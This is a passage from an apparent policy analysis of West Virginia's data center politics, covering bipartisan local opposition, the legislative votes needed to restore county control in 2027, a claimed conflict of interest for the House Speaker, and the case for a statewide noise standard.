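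Opposition to data centers also comes from both parties. In Berkeley County, the Republican delegate Chris Anders and the Democratic challenger, Lucia Valentine, both opposed data center development. In July the Republican state senator Laura Wakim Chapman wrote that news of a 100-megawatt data center in Wheeling had "blindsided" her. She won re-election in November. Republicans who share voters' complaints may be able to keep their seats.

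### What could pass in 2027

The new Democrats cannot change the law alone, but they can make it harder for Republicans to avoid the subject. *Democrats gain seats and power in West Virginia Legislature* (Beck, 2026) reports that with more than 20 House seats, Democrats can force recorded votes on amendments and stop the majority from rushing bills through. The state constitution requires a bill to be read on three different days unless four-fifths of the members present agree to skip the readings. If every member attends, the 79 House Republicans will be one vote short of four-fifths.

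Even if every Democrat voted for it, a bill restoring local control would need 30 Republican votes in the House (more than a third of the Republicans there) and 14 in the Senate (almost half). If Morrisey vetoed the bill, a majority of each chamber's members could override him if the legislature were still in session.

Democrats say they will take up data centers again in 2027, but a full repeal of the ban on local rules seems unlikely. Republicans have made fewer specific promises, though some may prefer a smaller change, such as earlier notice to counties, disclosure of water use or a statewide noise limit. Others defended the growth of data centers in June and said the risks were lower than constituents feared, according to GovTech's *Some West Virginia Lawmakers Support Data Centers Amid Pushback* (2026).

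House Speaker Roger Hanshaw, a Republican, is also a lawyer for Fundamental Data in the Ridgeline litigation, according to Howes (2026), in *Groups seek a hearing after procedural dismissals in Fundamental Data permit appeals*. Miller called this a conflict of interest and asked whether Hanshaw would give up the case or step back from legislation affecting his client. The concern is reasonable because the Speaker has a great deal of influence over which bills the House considers, although West Virginia's legislators are part-time and many have other jobs.

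Even if a bill passed, it might not affect Monarch's first phase. Counties would need time to write new rules, and legislators could exempt projects already under construction. Local control would matter more for Monarch's expansion to 8 GW and for projects that have not started. It would help only counties willing to use it, and many have never adopted zoning.

### The case for one state standard

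News and Sentinel's *WV leaders pledge ratepayer and water protections in new data center principles* (2026) reported that Morrisey and legislative leaders defended the state's approach in August with seven principles for data center development, while several other states were rushing to impose moratoriums. Developers value protection from moratoriums, and West Virginia can offer it more easily if its 55 counties cannot each impose one.

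A single standard has other advantages. A small county may not have the engineers or lawyers to review a gigawatt power plant, while the state can hire specialists and use them on every project. Much of the tax revenue also goes to residents outside the host county, so the state can argue that those residents deserve some say in whether a project goes ahead.

These are good reasons for the state to set standards, but it has not set any for noise or distance from homes, which leaves neighbors without the certainty that developers have.

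A binding limit on nighttime noise at the nearest homes would give developers the same rule in every county. The legislature could let counties enforce it, since they would need a sound meter and some training but no expertise in power plants. The limit would help people living near Monarch's engines, though Handley would still have no say over how many data centers are built in Mason County or where.
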